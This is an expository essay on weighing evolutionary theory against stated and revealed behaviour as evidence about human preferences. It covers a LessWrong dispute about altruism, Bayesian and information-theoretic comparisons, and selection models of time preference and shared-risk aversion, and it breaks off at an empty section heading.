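# Evolutionary theory and observed behaviour as evidence about human preferences

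## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

A preference is a disposition to rank one option above another, such as a meal above an empty stomach or a child's safety above one's own comfort. Broad and lasting preferences, such as a concern for strangers, are usually called values. Nobody can observe a preference directly, so researchers infer it from its causes or its effects. Evolutionary psychologists, who explain the mind as a product of natural selection, work from causes. They consider the conditions in which humans evolved and infer what selection would have led them to want. Survey researchers and most economists work from effects, using stated preferences (what people report wanting when asked) or revealed preferences (the rankings that people's choices imply).

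The two kinds of evidence are usually compatible. When they conflict, someone has to decide whether a theory about human origins should outweigh what a living person says and does.

### An argument about altruism

A short exchange from 2010 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about human rationality, shows the conflict clearly. On 10 August a pseudonymous writer, multifoliaterose, posted *Against Cryonics & For Cost-Effective Charity*. Cryonics is the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine will revive them, and it had vocal advocates on the forum. One was Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier post *Normal Cryonics* called parents who fail to sign up their children "lousy". Multifoliaterose compared the price of preservation, $80,000 to $150,000 at one provider, with the cost of saving a life through certain charities, about $1,000 by one estimate, and concluded that people moved by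 a general concern for others should give to the charities.

In the comments, multifoliaterose went further than the post, which did not call for anyone to die for strangers. Multifoliaterose wrote that a person too debilitated to contribute anything comparable to the cost of a heart transplant might prefer to decline the operation and let the money go to charity, and professed to have that preference.

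A critic replied that this was a mistake about multifoliaterose's own values. The critic held that people care more about themselves than about others, and that multifoliaterose "should be more selfish". The critic guessed that people care about themselves tens or thousands of times more than about a random stranger. The argument was that self-preservation is an evolutionary adaptation, a trait that natural selection produced, and that its presence makes equal concern for oneself and a stranger very unlikely.

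Another commenter objected that some people have knowingly given up their lives to offer a stranger a chance of survival. The critic answered, "Error of judgment. People are crazy." The critic was then asked why these people's judgment was crazy rather than their values, and how the critic could know their preferences better than they did.

The critic argued that the evolutionary reasons for expecting people to be selfish can outweigh their testimony that they are altruistic. People often hold confused beliefs about themselves, and humans have evolved tendencies that push them to profess altruism. If someone would profess altruism whether or not it were true, their testimony is weak evidence.

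This is a sound point about testimony, and it applies to far more than altruism, but it does not establish the critic's conclusion. An evolved cause is not evidence that a professed preference is fake, since hunger has an evolved cause too and hungry people really do want food. The National Humanities Center's *Moral Camouflage or Moral Monkeys?* (2010) describes selection for dispositions such as parental devotion and generosity among friends, which spread genes by making people care. Evolutionary theory does not always predict egoism either. Alger and Weibull's *Homo Moralis* (2012) found mixtures of selfishness and morality to be evolutionarily stable in a mathematical model of selection. The rescuers also acted on their professed preferences, and to dismiss those actions the critic also had to class them as errors. If a theorist discounts words as display and actions as mistakes, it is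 hard to see what a person could do that would count against the theory.

One of the critic's opponents pointed out that different cultures have contradictory mores and act on them, and asked whether evolution could really overwhelm every other influence. The opponents also asked what values are, and why anyone should believe in them, if they don't influence behaviour. The critic replied with a more modest claim than the original one, saying that humans have many drives and act on some balance of them, shaped by reflection and culture. On this view, people's values are what would remain once all the conflicts between their drives had been settled. The critic tentatively assumed that a person would end up with roughly the same values whatever order they met the moral arguments in, so cultural differences would cancel out. An opponent doubted this because each argument a person accepts also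 changes the standards by which they judge the next one. If so, the order matters and the cultural differences remain. The critic called the whole picture a "still confused informal understanding", and the thread did not pursue the question further.

### Hunger and the vocabulary of the dispute

Several of the words in that exchange carry more than one meaning, and hunger is a convenient case for pulling them apart.

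A preference is a ranking of options, as when a hungry person ranks a sandwich above a newspaper. A belief, such as the belief that the corner shop is open, is a view about how the world is, and it may be false. Someone who eats a poisonous mushroom, thinking it is edible, has an ordinary preference for food and a mistaken belief about the mushroom. An observer who saw only the meal could not tell this from a preference for poison, and separating preferences from beliefs is a large problem in its own right.

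An instinct is a pattern of response that develops without teaching. Some instincts involve wanting something, as when a newborn searches for the breast, but others involve no ranking of options. Another LessWrong post, *Ethics is not geometry*, gives the example of a hand that jerks back from a hot surface through a spinal reflex, without involving the cortex. The post argues that instinct, belief and preference are artificial categories. Its best example is a hypothetical moth that steers by holding a constant angle to the moon and so ends up circling a lamp. There may be no answer to whether the moth believes the lamp is the moon, has a preference about the moon, or just runs a motor program. The distinction is still useful for people, because a person's beliefs can change while their preferences stay the same. If the walker learns that the mushroom is deadly, he or she will drop it but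 still be hungry.

Fitness is the expected contribution of an organism's genes to later generations, including the contribution it makes by helping relatives who carry the same genes. An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised fitness in past environments, even if it no longer does so. The sociologist Kanazawa (2001) gives the standard example, the taste for sweet and fatty food, in *De Gustibus Est Disputandum*. For most of human evolution, calories were scarce and malnutrition was common. People who liked energy-rich food ate more of it, lived longer and had healthier children, who inherited the taste. Now that supermarkets make such food easy to get, the taste is still an adaptation, but it leads to obesity and may well lower fitness.

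Kanazawa and Hagen define the ancestral environment differently. Kanazawa equates it with the African savanna, where humans lived in bands of about fifty related hunter-gatherers until about 10,000 years ago. The anthropologist Hagen (2004), in *The Evolutionary Psychology FAQ*, rejects the idea of a single time or place and defines it as the selection pressures, meaning the features of the world that affected reproduction, over roughly the last 1,000 to 10,000 generations, or about 20,000 to 200,000 years for humans. Each adaptation then has its own ancestral environment, because the pressures that shaped vision, for example, differ from those that shaped digestion. Hagen's definition is safer to work with. Other primates seek out ripe fruit, so the human liking for sugar probably owes a lot to conditions much older than the savanna bands.

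The distinction between proximate and ultimate explanations matters most for the LessWrong dispute. A proximate explanation of why a woman eats a slice of cake describes the mechanisms at work in her, such as low blood sugar, the smell of the cake and her enjoyment of similar cakes in the past. An ultimate explanation describes why selection favoured creatures that respond this way. Both can be true because they answer different questions. The ultimate explanation doesn't describe a hidden motive, such as eating cake in order to have descendants.

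*Ethics is not geometry* contrasts an "evolutionary preference" for good nutrition with an "organismal preference" for fat, sugar and salt. Only the organismal one is a preference in the sense used here, a disposition that some person has. Contraception illustrates the difference. Sexual desire exists because it led to children, yet few people would tell a couple using birth control that they have misunderstood their own desires. By the same reasoning, a rescuer who dies for a stranger has lowered her fitness, but that alone does not show that she made an error.

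### Explaining, predicting and replacing

People who say that evolution shows what humans want may be making any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength.

The mildest claim is that evolution explains why people have preferences at all, and why they have many of the ones they do. Even sharp critics of evolutionary psychology can accept much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* reports that most philosophers of biology regard the field as "deeply flawed" but do not therefore dismiss evolutionary theory as irrelevant to human psychology.

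A bolder claim is that evolutionary theory helps to predict preferences. Hagen notes that humans have met venomous snakes for 200,000 years, which is long enough for a protective aversion to evolve, and cars for about 100, which is not. A theorist can therefore predict an innate aversion to snakes and none to cars, even though cars now kill far more people. Hagen cautions that a full list of ancestral problems would be a list of mechanisms that *could* have evolved. Experimenters can use it to decide what to test for, but whether humans have any particular mechanism "becomes an empirical question".

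The strongest claim is that evolutionary theory can replace data on preferences, so a theorist with a good account of selection could do without surveys and observed choices, or overrule them. The critic on LessWrong had to assume something close to this to claim that multifoliaterose and the rescuers who died were wrong about their own preferences.

Explanation usually starts from a known result and works back. A geologist can explain a valley by the river that cut it, but could not have drawn the valley from the rainfall records. Similarly, even if selection made our preferences, understanding selection may not be enough to tell us what they are.

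A need does not guarantee that a trait will evolve to meet it. Hagen describes a grazing animal that regularly eats a plant whose toxin damages its sperm. An enzyme that neutralised the toxin would spread if the right mutation arose, but it may never arise. In other cases, several traits could meet the same need. Scarce calories could favour a taste for sweetness, a habit of eating whatever one's mother ate, or a hunger that tracks body fat regardless of flavour.

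General claims about what people like are also imprecise. Knowing that people like sugar does not tell us how much company, sleep or money a given person would give up to get it. The critic's own estimate of "tens or thousands" has the same weakness, since it spans at least two orders of magnitude. Someone who values a stranger's life at a tenth of her own will act very differently from someone who values it at a thousandth.

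### Kanazawa's proposal

The most explicit early attempt to put evolution to work as a theory of what people want came from sociology. Rational choice theory, which sociologists share with economists, explains behaviour as people's best effort to get what they want within the limits that society sets. Kanazawa writes this as

y = f(X, x)

where y is a person's behaviour, X stands for the constraints of institutions and social structure, and x for the person's values and preferences. The function f is the rule that turns these into action, such as maximising expected utility, or learning, or imitation. The theory can account for X, because today's institutions grew out of yesterday's behaviour. It has no account of x. Economists traditionally replied that there is no disputing about tastes, a Latin maxim that Kanazawa's title turns around. They can measure x by watching what people choose,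 but the measurement does not say where the preferences came from.

Kanazawa proposes that evolutionary psychology fill the gap. In his account, evolved mechanisms interact with a person's environment to produce preferences. Learning, social norms and other existing explanations remain as proximate causes, and evolution is the ultimate cause.

The case for explaining preferences by evolution is strongest on learning. Psychologists say that people come to value what has rewarded them, but a reward is usually defined as whatever makes the preceding behaviour more frequent, so the explanation risks being circular. Evolution can avoid this by explaining why some things are rewarding. For example, sugar is rewarding and Brussels sprouts mostly aren't, which Kanazawa attributes to the calories in sugar and a mildly toxic compound in the sprouts. Even B. F. Skinner, the leading theorist of learning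 by reward, wrote that the capacity to be reinforced must go back to natural selection.

Kanazawa also sets limits, writing that evolutionary psychology can explain "numerous" values but "cannot explain all values and preferences". It complements rational choice theory rather than replaces it. It predicts behaviour that fails to serve fitness where modern conditions differ from ancestral ones. Kanazawa suggests that people vote in national elections because their brains treat the electorate as a band of fifty, but calls this idea "highly speculative".

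A further limit is that, in Kanazawa's examples, the same universal mechanism produces opposite preferences in different circumstances. Two American citizens, Smith and Jones, share the same evolved capacity to learn from success and failure. Smith voted for the losing presidential candidates in 1992 and 1996 and now prefers to stay at home, while Jones voted for the winner both times and now prefers to vote. Similarly, the Ache of Paraguay share hunted meat across the group but keep gathered plants within the family. Kanazawa adopts the explanation that hunting depends heavily on luck, while success in gathering depends mostly on effort. Knowing what Smith prefers therefore requires knowing what has happened to him. Kanazawa's proposal supports the claim that evolution explains preferences and gives some support to the claim that it predicts them, but it does not remove the need to collect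 data.

### What "evolutionary theory alone" may use

A fair comparison of evolutionary reasoning and behavioural evidence must keep the two separate, which is difficult. Evolutionary theory alone means predicting preferences from natural selection and facts about ancestral conditions, without data on what people today want or do. The theorist may use the logic of inheritance and selection, the length of human childhood, the scarcity of calories, and the number of generations for which snakes were a danger, but not surveys or sales figures. Present-day hunter-gatherers are a borderline case, because the variability of their food supply can be a clue to ancestral conditions, but what they say they want is data about living people.

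A theorist's own experience of human beings is the hardest input to exclude. Everyone who has derived the taste for sugar from ancestral scarcity had already eaten sugar. A theorist who had never met a human might have predicted the hunger that ignores flavour instead, and defended it just as well. The story about Brussels sprouts also begins with a dislike that every parent knows, and the toxin is brought in afterwards to explain it. Such explanations may be correct, but they can't show that a theorist would have predicted the preference from the theory alone. To show that, a theorist has to commit to a prediction before seeing the answer, ideally on a point where common experience gives no hint, and set out the derivation so that others can check whether the opposite result would have followed as easily.

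Evolutionary psychologists mostly test their hypotheses with ordinary psychological methods, asking people in many countries to rank pictures or describe an ideal partner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the complaint that such tests provide evidence about the preference but not about its supposed origin, because a response can be common worldwide without being the product of any particular episode of selection.

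By this standard, the critic on LessWrong was relying on observed behaviour as well as evolution. We learn by watching people that they protect themselves and that they like to profess altruism. The critic set some observations of human behaviour against others and used evolution to support the ones they preferred.

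## How to compare evidence from causes with evidence from effects

Both sides of the LessWrong argument had evidence, but they had no agreed way to weigh one kind against the other. Probability theory can provide one if we treat a preference as an unknown quantity partway along a chain of causes from natural selection to the person's choices. We can then ask how much knowing about selection or about the choices reduces our uncertainty about the preference.

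### From selection to choice

The chain has five stages:

selection history → genome → development and learning → latent preference → choice

A latent preference is one that researchers infer as a cause of what a person says or does. Suppose a woman named Ann likes sweet food. Selection made the gene variants behind that liking common, and Ann inherited some of them. The puddings she ate as a child and her household's rules about sweets then influenced how strong the liking was by adulthood. Whether she orders cake on a given afternoon depends on that liking, but also on the price, her last meal and what she believes is in the cake.

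Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, described a shorter chain, with a psychological mechanism between evolution and behaviour. They argued that natural selection cannot select behaviour itself. It gave us mechanisms that produce behaviour, just as it gave us the teeth and stomach acid that produce digestion. A newly hatched herring gull, for example, pecks at a red dot on its parent's beak, which causes the parent to bring up food. The chick needs only a rule connecting a sight to a movement. Someone who understood such mechanisms could predict behaviour more exactly than someone who knew only which strategies had promoted fitness, since the strategies allow "only approximate prediction". Cosmides and Tooby were founders of evolutionary psychology and had reason to emphasise its predictive power, which makes this concession somewhat more credible.

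Much of the imprecision comes from development and learning, because genes do not fix an outcome regardless of environment. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, point out that diet decides whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen, but no diet will turn her into a dog. Evolved programs of development determine which features of the environment matter and what effect they have. Nobody knows in much detail how these programs work for human values. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, write that the abundant research on values has neglected the psychological mechanisms by which culture shapes them. A theorist who reasons forward from selection has to account for these mechanisms to predict anyone's preferences.

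### Prior, likelihood and information

Before looking at anyone's behaviour, a theorist can assign a probability to each preference a person might have. These probabilities are the prior. Behaviour comes in through the likelihood, which is the probability that a person with a given preference would act in the way observed. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(preference | choice) = P(choice | preference) × P(preference) / P(choice)

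The vertical bar means "given". The left-hand side, the posterior, is the probability of the preference once we have seen the choice. The denominator is the probability of the choice averaged over all the preferences the person might have. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

The rule makes the critic's point about testimony precise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evolutionary reasoning puts the probability that a given person cares strongly about strangers at 10%. Suppose also that 95% of people who care would profess altruism, and so would 90% of people who don't. Hearing someone profess it then raises the probability only to about 10.5%. If instead the person does something that caring people are nine times as likely to do as others, the probability rises to 50%. The claim that people profess altruism whether or not they care is about how likely they are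 to say something, so it doesn't change how likely they are to die for a stranger if they do or don't care.

In moving from 10% to 50%, an observer learns something and ends up less certain than before. A sensible measure of informativeness therefore has to average over the results that might turn up. The usual one goes back to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley, which, as *Optimal experimental design* (2024) recounts, proposed judging an experiment by the information it can be expected to yield. Writing θ for the preference and y for the data,

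informativeness of y about θ = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)]

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one answer is certain and one bit for a fair coin toss. E is the average over possible data, weighted by their probability. The result is never negative, and it is zero only if the data and the preference are independent. We can apply the same formula to evidence from causes by letting y stand for a fact about ancestral conditions.

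The calculation relies on the researcher's prior and likelihood. If the likelihood is wrong, the calculated uncertainty can shrink while the estimate moves away from the truth.

### When earlier causes become redundant

An intermediate cause can make the causes before it irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* defines this relation, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach named screening off. C screens A off from E if

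P(E | A and C) = P(E | C)

so that once we know C, learning A doesn't change the probability of E. Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* uses the example of a pavement that is more often slippery at night because a sprinkler runs then. Someone who already knows whether the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the pavement from the time of day. This holds only if the night has no other route to the pavement, such as dew.

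In Ann's case, a full account of her genome and of everything that shaped her as she grew up would screen off selection history from her preferences, so we would no longer need to know that calories were once scarce. But *Screening-Off and Causal Incompleteness* (Sober and Steel, 2013) presents a theorem that, under fairly general conditions, if several causes together screen one event off from another, none of them does so alone. Ann's genome alone would probably not screen off selection history, because selection also shaped which regular features of the environment human development relies on. A theorist who knew about those features could therefore still add to what we learn from her genome.

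Ann's choices are effects of her preference, and observing them does not make selection history irrelevant. If she orders cake once, she may love cake or she may have missed lunch, and knowing that humans generally evolved to like sugar helps us judge which is more likely. Selection history loses its value only as her choices accumulate and make her preference clear.

Ann's choices are one step from her preference in the chain, and selection history is three steps away. Her choices may still be the worse evidence, because one very noisy step can lose more information than three reliable ones. *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (Sober and Steel, 2013) states a relevant theorem, the data processing inequality, for a chain running from a distant cause through a nearer cause to an effect. If the nearer cause screens off the distant one, the distant cause and the effect carry no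 more information about each other than either carries about the nearer cause. So selection history carries no more information about Ann's choices than about her preference. The theorem does not establish whether selection history or her choices carry more information about her preference.

The kind of selection matters too. Sober and Steel modelled a population of fixed size in which, at each moment, one individual reproduces and one dies. They found that we learn relatively little about a trait's past frequency from the fact that everyone has it now if selection steadily favoured it, because the population would probably have ended up in the same place from many starting points. We learn more if the trait spread by chance, and still more if selection favoured whichever trait was already in the majority.

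The same result means that predicting a preference from its evolutionary causes sometimes requires knowing the starting point. Where selection pushed hard in one direction, as it probably did for liking energy-rich food, a theorist can largely ignore the starting point. But where a trait was advantageous only because most others already had it, as may be true of some social preferences, the outcome depends on a starting point that left no record.

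### A worked illustration

The following numbers are invented and serve only to show how the two kinds of evidence trade off. Suppose that we can measure the strength of some preference on a scale, and that we judge an estimate by its expected squared error, the average squared distance from the truth. Assume that:

- theory estimates the species average with an error of variance 1;
- people differ from the species average with variance 1;
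- each choice reflects the person's preference plus random noise of variance 4.

We want to estimate Ann's preference. With theory alone, the best guess is the predicted species average. Its squared error is 2, of which 1 comes from the theory's mistake about the species average and 1 from Ann's difference from that average. A perfect theory of the species average would remove the first part and leave an error of 1.

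A single choice without any theory has a squared error of 4, so even the imperfect theory is more accurate. Averaging n choices reduces the expected squared error to 4/n. The average of two of Ann's choices is therefore as accurate as the imperfect theory, and the average of four is as accurate as the perfect one.

To combine independent estimates, we add their precisions (one divided by the variance) and invert the total. The perfect theory has a precision of 1, and so do the four choices taken together, so the total is 2 and the squared error is 0.5.

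| Evidence about Ann | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Imperfect theory alone | 2 |
| Perfect theory of the species average | 1 |
| Four of her choices, no theory | 1 |
| Imperfect theory and four choices | 0.67 |
| Perfect theory and four choices | 0.5 |

How informative evolutionary theory is depends partly on what else we know. If all the errors follow a bell curve, halving the variance provides half a bit of information. Perfecting the theory would therefore give half a bit to someone who has never seen Ann choose, but only about a fifth of a bit to someone who has seen her choose four times.

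So far the errors in reading choices have been random. Now suppose researchers misread every choice in the same direction, by 1.5 units, perhaps because they overlook a mistaken belief that Ann holds about her options. More data will average out the noise but not the misreading. As the number of choices grows, the squared error approaches 1.5² = 2.25, which is larger than the error from the imperfect theory alone. Combining the choices with the theory doesn't help researchers who are unaware of the problem, because Bayes' rule gives the prior less weight as data accumulate, so the researchers become very sure of an answer that is 1.5 units off.

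Researchers who suspect a misreading with a typical size of 1.5, but do not know its direction, should treat even an unlimited number of observed choices as one estimate with variance 2.25. Combining this estimate with the imperfect theory gives a squared error of about 1.06, which is lower than either achieves alone. This is the best case for the critic's way of arguing. If we have good reason to think that people's words or actions mislead us, we should give real weight to a theory of what selection favoured. But that reason has to come from somewhere other than the theory's disagreement with the data, because otherwise we would be using the theory to judge the evidence that is meant to test it.

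The illustration also favours theory, because it assumes that theorists know how accurate their predictions are. A theorist who derived a preference after the fact, as with the Brussels sprouts, has no record of successful predictions to estimate that variance of 1 from.

### What we are trying to predict

The result is different if we are estimating the species average. If we observe one choice from each of five randomly chosen people, each choice differs from the species average with variance 1 + 4 = 5, so the mean of the five has a squared error of 1, the same as the imperfect theory. With 500 people, the error falls to 0.01. We could then predict a stranger's preference with a squared error of 1.01. A perfect theory of the species would make the survey unnecessary, but it would only reduce this error to 1.

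This result can fail if researchers misread everyone's choices in the same way. If they read every choice as 1.5 units too high, even a survey of everyone on Earth would estimate the species average with a squared error of 2.25, compared with 1 for the imperfect theory.

The same misreading does no harm when we estimate differences between people. Suppose we want to know how much more Ann likes sweet food than Ben does. The 1.5-unit error is in both estimates, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. With forty choices from each person, the squared error of the difference is 0.2. With only a theory about the species average, we would have to guess that Ann and Ben like sweet food equally, and the squared error would be 2.

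That limitation follows from how selection builds complex traits. A complex psychological mechanism needs many genes working together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. Tooby and Cosmides argue that if the genes for such a mechanism varied much from person to person, children would rarely inherit a complete working set. The basic design must therefore be nearly universal, just as almost everyone has a stomach, though stomachs vary in shape. They regard most heritable differences in personality as genetic noise or as by-products of selection for something else. Their main candidate is selection for biochemical variety, which makes it harder for parasites adapted to a parent to infect the children. If they are right, natural selection never favoured many of the differences between Ann's preferences and Ben's, so a theorist cannot derive those differences from an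 advantage they gave, even though they affect what Ann and Ben do.

Evolutionary theory can provide some evidence about who differs from whom when selection produced distinct designs or flexible ones. Tooby and Cosmides treat male and female as distinct designs. Preferences may also change with age or respond to a person's situation. Cosmides and Tooby's examples include size, health, fighting ability and the number of siblings a person can rely on. If such factors explained half of the variance between people in the illustration, a theorist who knew the species average, Ann's circumstances and the exact effect of each circumstance could reduce the squared error from 1 to 0.5. The theorist wouldn't need data on what Ann wants or does, but a general argument that people respond adaptively to their situation doesn't supply the exact effects.

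Behaviour in new conditions is harder to predict from either kind of evidence, because past choices were made in past conditions and adaptations evolved in ancestral ones. Even *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a LessWrong post about AI that proposes defining human values through evolutionary psychology, acknowledges that its predictions become unreliable far from the conditions in which people evolved. The post also says that evolved moral intuitions rank outcomes only approximately and partially. For example, they clearly rule out killing everyone, but many different sets of detailed preferences fit them equally well.

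### Billions of lives and one evolutionary history

Quintin Pope, who writes about AI alignment, has made an argument from sample size that seems to favour behavioural evidence heavily. He was responding to people who pointed out that evolution selected humans for fitness without making them care about fitness, and who warned that an AI might likewise not come to care about what its developers trained it to do. He argued that the way individual humans acquire values from experience is a better guide to AI training. Each of the billions of humans has a somewhat different brain, upbringing and set of rewards, and so is a separate data point, whereas the human species evolved only once. Researchers can also observe and experiment on people learning today, while the selection pressures of the distant past are obscure. Pope tentatively gave human learning about 60% of the weight and evolution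 about 4%, with the rest going to other sources, and later shifted a good deal of weight towards results from machine learning.

The argument only partly applies to what people want. Observing many lives does let researchers estimate the average preference precisely and see how preferences vary with upbringing, which a single shared history cannot show. But if researchers misread everyone's choices in the same way, observing a billion people will not correct the error. Counting human evolution as happening "only once" also understates the evolutionary evidence, because it included many episodes of selection and theorists can compare humans with other primates. Other people's lives also help only up to a point in estimating what Ann wants. In the illustration, observing everyone else on Earth without any misreading would reduce the squared error to 1, and observing four of Ann's own choices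 would then halve it.

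## Preferences derived from models of natural selection

The theorist in the illustration about Ann could put a number on a preference and knew how far off it was likely to be. Some economists and anthropologists have tried to produce such numbers. They imagine a population whose members inherit different preferences, and so behave differently and leave different numbers of surviving descendants. After enough generations, nearly everyone descends from the people whose preferences made their line grow fastest. These researchers work out which preferences those were without asking people what they prefer.

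In *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, the economists Robson and Samuelson (2026) apply demographic models of this kind to economic preferences. Researchers have run many experiments on these preferences without reaching a consensus. If several accounts fit the experimental results, a good argument about selection might at least rule some of them out.

### A discount rate from genetics

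Most people would rather have a benefit now than the same benefit later. Economists measure this impatience with a discount rate, the percentage of value a benefit loses for each year it is delayed. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers calculated the discount rate that natural selection should have produced.

Suppose a mother can use some resource now or invest it for her daughter, who will receive the proceeds one generation later, at the age her mother is today. Because the two women are the same age when they benefit, each can expect the same number of future children, and equal help does equal good to their reproduction. But a daughter inherits only half of her mother's genes. A gene that disposes mothers to invest therefore breaks even only if the investment doubles in the meantime. With a yearly rate i and a generation of T years,

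½ × e^(iT) = 1, so i = ln 2 / T

Rogers took a generation length of 28.9 years from Taiwanese records of 1906. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) by this length gives a rate of 0.024, or about 2% a year. The full formula adds the rate of population growth, since a birth in a larger population is a smaller share of the gene pool, but that growth averaged close to zero over prehistory. Rogers argued that the long-term real interest rate (the rate after inflation) should also be about 2%, and judged this reasonably consistent with observation.

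Individuals look much less patient than theory predicts. In *Impatience and aggregate risk*, the economist Jason Collins (2013) contrasts theoretical discount rates of a couple of per cent with empirical findings of 10% or more. To be worth waiting for, a benefit one generation away has to be twice as large as an immediate one at a rate of 2.4%, and nearly sixteen times as large at 10%.

Part of the gap arises because experimenters usually offer people a choice between getting money themselves sooner and getting it later, whereas the factor of two in Rogers's formula applies to a benefit that goes to a child. When the investor collects the benefit herself, Rogers finds no extra discounting for delay as such. She may still prefer to have it early, because she expects to be richer later or because she will have fewer children still to come.

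A fuller version of the model drops the assumption that the mother knows who will benefit. The benefit goes to the investor or whichever descendant can use it to do most for the investor's genes when it arrives. Using birth and death schedules from populations without modern family planning, Rogers calculated that a 20-year-old woman should discount benefits at 5.9% a year over the next five years, but at an average of 3.2% a year over the next twenty. For delays of more than fifty years, when only descendants will be alive to benefit, the rate settles near 2% at any age. The model implies that young adults should be more impatient than their elders. In support, Rogers cites young adults' high crime rates and studies that found rapid discounting among college students and slow discounting among people near retirement. All of this evidence was known before the model, and crime among the young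 has many other possible explanations.

Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, a comment that shares Rogers's title, call the original paper path-breaking but argue that its 2% interest rate does not follow. The formula describes a mother who invests for her daughter and is indifferent about investing slightly more. But a 20-year-old saving for her newborn must wait 20 years for the daughter to reach the mother's current age, and ln 2 / 20 gives 3.5%. A 30-year-old must wait 30 years, which gives 2.3%. No single interest rate can leave both women indifferent, so most mothers will make no such transfer, and the transfer therefore cannot determine the interest rate.

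Robson and Szentes also object to how Rogers values children. His model calculates a person's expected future births from age alone, but children who receive more from their parents survive better, so two children of the same age can differ in reproductive prospects. In their worked example, parents who followed Rogers's valuation would save too little. They add that the model omits the chance that the intended recipient dies first.

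Rogers anticipated some of this. He conceded in the 1994 paper that a mother may make no transfer, and partly for that reason he offered the version with an unknown beneficiary. That version supports 2% as a claim about how people should value very long delays. It does not support 2% as a prediction of the interest rate, which also depends on people actually saving and lending on those terms, and it keeps the valuation of children that Robson and Szentes reject.

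Other models differ from Rogers's on which age groups should be most impatient. For delays of five to ten years, Rogers predicts that children discount slowly, young adults very fast, and older adults at rates in between. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* concludes that discount rates are probably U-shaped across age, which is close to the opposite. Rogers also finds that discount rates are nearly the same whether life expectancy at birth is 20 or 80, because a population of constant size must offset high mortality with high fertility. In Robson and Robalino's (2025) model, in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, by contrast, the discount rate equals the mortality rate if the population is stable and deaths are independent. The models all imply that selection should make adults discount the future to some extent, but I would not put much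 weight on anything more specific, especially a precise discount rate.

### Risks that everyone shares

In 1996, Arthur Robson derived a less familiar prediction about two gambles that offer a person the same odds but differ in what happens to everyone else.

Imagine people who reproduce without sex, so that each child has one parent. In good conditions a person leaves 1.7 surviving offspring on average, and in bad conditions 0.5. (The numbers are invented.) In one population, each person's conditions depend on a separate coin toss. In a large population about half the tosses come up heads, so numbers change each generation by the arithmetic mean:

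(1.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.1

In the other population, a single toss settles conditions for everyone, as a drought might. Now good and bad generations follow one another and their effects multiply. Over many generations, growth approaches the geometric mean:

√(1.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.92

If each population starts with 1,000 people, the first will have grown to about 2,600 after ten generations. The second will have shrunk to about 440 if it has five good generations and five bad ones. Its expected size is also 2,600, but that average is high largely because of a few very lucky runs of heads.

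Suppose people can instead choose a safe option that always yields exactly one surviving offspring. Selection then favours taking the gamble when everyone tosses separately, because 1.1 is more than 1, and refusing it when one toss decides for all, because 0.92 is less than 1. The model therefore predicts that people will be more wary of a risk they share with everyone than of an identical risk they run alone. Standard economic theory predicts no difference, because it assumes people consider only their own chances.

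Whether natural selection disfavours shared risk relative to individual risk depends on how the modeller treats time. Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes found no difference in a model where people reproduce and die continuously, at the same rates at every age. Growth rates in that model add up over time, so only their arithmetic average matters. Robson and Samuelson later showed that the difference generally returns once fertility or mortality varies with age, as it does in humans, although in some cases selection favours the shared risk. Robson and Robalino accept that the dispute "cannot be resolved on a purely theoretic basis".

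Robalino and Ryan Oprea ran an experiment in which each subject stacked up to 50 boxes, and a laser then fired at a random height. The subject earned money for every box if the laser missed the stack, and nothing if it hit. Someone indifferent to risk would stack 25, and subjects playing alone averaged 19.5. In another version, the subject's choice also applied to 30 other people, who all faced the same laser. Subjects took less risk in this version, even though their own odds had not changed.

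The subjects' caution might have come from a dislike of gambling with other people's money, so in a further version they chose only for themselves. They could see the stacks of 30 others who faced the same shot, and they were again more cautious. When the experimenters hung the subject's stack from the ceiling, so that the subject tended to win when the others lost, the extra caution disappeared.

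This is better evidence for the evolutionary approach than any agreement with known facts about impatience, because Robson published the prediction long before the experiment and few people would have guessed it from everyday life. The effect is small, though. Oprea and Robalino summarised attitudes to risk with a number that equals 1 for someone indifferent to risk. When subjects chose for the whole group, it fell by 0.0118 from 0.738, which is statistically significant and about the size of the usual difference between men and women. Applying the theory to 31 people in a laboratory, rather than to a population facing a drought, also requires assuming that selection produced a rule of thumb that carries over to small groups. And Robatto and Szentes's model, which is also evolutionary, predicted no effect, so the experiment itself helped determine which evolutionary theory to accept.

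Shared risk may also help explain the puzzle about impatience. Average population growth over the 1.8 million years of human evolution must have been almost exactly zero, and Robson and Robalino put ordinary deaths from accident and disease at about 2% a year. Together, these figures imply a discount rate of only 2%. But growth can also average zero when a population grows quickly for long stretches and then collapses, a pattern Collins compares to the teeth of a saw. While the population is growing, a child born later makes up a smaller share of it, so selection favours having children sooner.

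Robson and Robalino quantify this using birth rates based on the Ache of Paraguay. Without any deaths before the age of 45, such a population would grow by about 5.5% a year. Long-run growth is zero if, in addition to ordinary deaths, there is a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that only 3% of people survive. The predicted discount rate is then 5.5%, even though catastrophes add at most one percentage point to anyone's yearly chance of dying. They say that most estimates made outside the laboratory are about 5%. Experiments often give much higher rates, which they suspect partly reflect the difficulty of the task.

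I find the mechanism plausible but the figure unconvincing. A 1% yearly chance means that a disaster kills 97% of people about once a century. Robson and Robalino admit that this sounds "suspiciously severe", and they point to genetic evidence that the ancestral population fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago. That is evidence of one collapse, whereas the figure implies about one every century. They also mention a milder pattern, a 5% yearly chance of losing half the population, but that means a disaster about every twenty years. The model was built to explain the gap between theory and measured impatience, and nobody has an independent record of how often such disasters happened. Without knowing the measured rates, a theorist would have had little reason to settle on 5%.

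### Why people want more than offspring

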